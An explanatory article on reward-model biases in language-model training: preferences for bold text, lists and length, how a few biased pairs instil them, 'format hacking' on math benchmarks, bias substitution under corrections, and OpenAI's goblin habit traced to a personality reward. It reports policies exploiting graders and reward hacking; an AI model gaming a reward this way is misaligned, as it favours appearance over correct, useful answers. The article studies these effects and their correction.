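| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

All five favoured bold text, but they differed sharply on emojis. A policy trained with FsfairX would plausibly use bold and drop emojis, while one trained with Skywork-Critic would use both. Other researchers made OffsetBias by retraining FsfairX to remove several biases, but not the formatting ones. It favours bold less strongly than FsfairX does, and lists more strongly.

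A score above 50% isn't always a fault, since a list of steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph. The preference does harm when format outweighs content. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold text and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX scored the false answer 0.016 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives nearly even odds, but training methods that use only which answer scored higher would still reinforce the false one.

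### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model acquires such a preference. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a training set, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in format, with the formatted answer labelled better.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
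| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The figures for bold and lists come from separate runs, each with only that type of pair added. The set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

The design helps explain why so few added pairs were enough. The two answers in each added pair have the same content, so only the format can account for the label. The rest of the data had no formatted answers left, so it couldn't offset the resulting preference for formatting. In an ordinary dataset, where formatted answers sometimes lose, 100 such pairs would presumably have less effect.

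The researchers then used these reward models to train policies. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training with each of the four reward models increased both.

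One of the four, the reward model trained without any formatted answers, was nearly neutral about lists, yet the policy trained with it also wrote more of them. This is probably because the answers it ranked first for other qualities often contained lists, and DPO reinforces everything in the winning answer. If so, a format can spread even when the grader has no preference for it.

Methods that collect new answers from the policy as it changes amplified the habits further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a model trained this way used about as much bold text and as many lists as one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds increased both.

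### Longer answers and the wrong box

More recent graders have similar effects. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. They compared several sources of reward. One was their own system, RLAR, in which a language model finds or writes a suitable grader for each task. Another was GPT-5, which marked each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer.

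Policies trained with the GPT-5 judge produced outputs 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from mechanical checks, according to the paper. The average lengths it reports imply a larger difference, with the GPT-5 policies' outputs 43% longer than RLAR's for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen.

Feng and colleagues attribute the extra length to a bias towards verbosity in language-model graders, but their comparison doesn't rule out other causes. The judge's prompt contains no instruction to favour long answers, but GPT-5 was both the judge and the writer of many reference answers, so a policy could have scored higher by writing about as fully as GPT-5 does. Mechanical checks on mathematics and code give no credit for explanation and may have shortened the outputs used for comparison. The policies trained with GPT-5 as judge scored highest on the conversation test, but GPT-5 graded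 that test too, so the result can't show whether the extra length helped anyone.

The same study found a stranger effect on two sets of math problems. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and the model was told to put four hash marks before the final number. Hendrycks-MATH contains harder competition problems, and the model was told to put its answer in a box. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that the scoring program accepted after training with different rewards.

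| Reward in training | GSM8K | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| SkyLlama (reward model) | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| SkyQwen (reward model) | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| SeedX (reward model) | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Mechanical checks, where available | 95.3% | 53.8% |

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the three policies that scored zero on GSM8K had put every answer in a box. The scoring program looks for a number in a different format, so it marks a correct number in a box as wrong. The other results also suggest a formatting problem, because a model that solves 73% of competition problems can still add, and even a policy that was bad at arithmetic would get some of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right. Rescoring the outputs with a program that accepts either format would give the policies' true accuracy, but the paper doesn't report this.

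Feng and colleagues call the result format hacking. That may be too strong, because they don't show that a box earned more reward than hash marks. The reward models' scores may not have depended on whether a solution followed the instruction, in which case the policy lost no reward by using one format for everything. Scoring the same solutions with both endings would show which explanation is right. Either way, these reward models gave too small a penalty for breaking an instruction that a short program can check.

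### Separating format from quality

Deleting formatted answers from the training data is the obvious correction, but it discards a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tested an alternative in which the reward model gives each answer two scores, one for quality, $r_Q$, and one for format, $r_F$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses their sum, so together they still have to explain the labellers' choices. A second term in the training loss determines which score explains what:

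$$|\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Training minimises this term, which pushes the correlation between quality and format towards zero and the correlation between $r_F$ and format towards one. In the example with 100 pairs, $r_F$ would absorb the bonus of 0.41 for lists. The developer then throws $r_F$ away and trains policies on $r_Q$ alone. (The paper's text names the format score as the one to keep, which must be a slip.)

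Bold text was a problem for the method because it appears in fewer than 2% of answers. Many batches contain none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs that contained bold text and skipping the second term for batches without it. The table shows the effect on format preference and on accuracy in RewardBench, a test in which the reward model picks the better of two answers. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy figures leave out pairs in which only one answer had the format.

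| Correction | Bold chosen | List chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Delete formatted answers | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two scores for bold, no grouping | 53.5 | – | 81.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Two scores for bold and lists, with grouping | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

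Deleting formatted answers removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy in every category. With grouping, the two-score model removed nearly all of the preference for bold text and lists with almost no loss of accuracy, and did better than the uncorrected model on reasoning.

If better answers really do contain more lists, forcing $r_Q$ to have zero correlation with lists takes away some credit for quality. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length not change a reward model's score when correctness is the same. Mathematics questions suit this test because a correct answer can be a single number or a padded version, which averages 477 words. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests the same problem on ordinary conversation, using 1,000 pairs of real answers in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one.

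### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, but didn't train a policy with it. A reward model can pass a test on fixed pairs and still have an unexpected effect in training, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score:

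$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

With $\lambda = 8$, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. The table compares results with and without this penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A plausible reason is that the policy shortened its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt.

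Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction for one feature shifts the policy towards another feature that the reward model also favours. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out. A successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical scores on the set, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward, and those answers aren't in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reports enough to establish that it removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Twelve report that policies improved, but not what happened to features such as confidence.

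They also retested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. The result for answers to the same prompt would matter more in GRPO training, because GRPO only compares those answers.

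Shinoda and colleagues tried a more selective correction. They looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity tracked one of five features, such as length or exclamation marks, and fixed each neuron at its median value, which affected under 2% of the neurons. When they used a small corrected reward model to label training data for Gemma 2, its answers were less than 2% shorter than with the uncorrected one. A simple length penalty made answers 22% shorter, but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. An increase that small could be chance, though it is also what would happen if the model were substituting exclamation marks for length. The selective correction avoided this increase but left most of the extra length in place.

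### Goblins in ChatGPT

Training can give a model a very specific preference that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a single reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

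The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and Gizmodo reports that some users saw the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at where the word appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and one of them, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

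The Nerdy system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That explains some whimsy, but it doesn't mention goblins or explain why they became more common with each model. OpenAI suspected its training and used Codex, its coding agent, to search for the cause. Codex compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

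This comparison used answers to the same task, but the answers also differed in other ways. Playful answers are more likely to mention a goblin, and the reward was meant to favour playful answers, so the grader may have been rewarding playfulness rather than the word "goblin". Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The effect on the policy is much the same either way, because training reinforces every word of a high-scoring answer, as it does with lists.

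### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creatures also appeared without it. To find out why, the company tracked mentions of creatures during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions with the prompt doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers, mentions without it would also roughly double, perhaps from 0.13 to 0.26, and would still be far less common than with the prompt.

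The simplest explanation is that the model uses the same parameters under every prompt, so a change made for one prompt can affect the others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by fine-tuning small open models on examples that always mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under most other prompts, while models trained under some more distinctive prompts mostly mentioned them only under the training prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, a behaviour tended to spread further if the model's internal response to the training prompt resembled its response to no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

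OpenAI also describes a second route, through training data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation, as QED-Nano did from DeepSeekMath-V2. This can create a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins.
2. The policy mentions goblins more often.
3. Some of its answers go into the fine-tuning data.
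4. The model trained on that data mentions goblins more readily, even before any reward.

OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and further searches turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from imitation and how much from the shared parameters.

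The system prompt attached to the reused answers could strongly affect how widely goblins spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on goblins under particular prompts, mentions were on average 63.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others. When they first trained the models on goblins with no system prompt, the gap after the second stage was only 4.8 points. Part of that is to be expected, since the first stage would already have spread goblins to every prompt. But reused answers could also spread them across prompts if they entered OpenAI's data without the Nerdy prompt that originally produced them.

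### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Retiring it removed the prompt under which most of the mentions had appeared, but didn't change the model's parameters. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training, too late to correct it in that model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes its opening words, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons", and the list also includes trolls, ogres and pigeons.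 The instruction allows creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. It suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

The account includes no results from a model trained entirely after the correction. Removing the reward and filtering the data should together work for the words OpenAI knows about, but a word filter would miss other creatures, or the same style of metaphor without a creature.

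Zhao and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages a model training under one prompt from changing how it behaves under a reference persona, such as the ordinary assistant. The method doesn't require a list of words. In their reinforcement learning test, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains. A penalty like this might have kept the goblins within the Nerdy setting during reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from copying Nerdy answers into the next model's training data.
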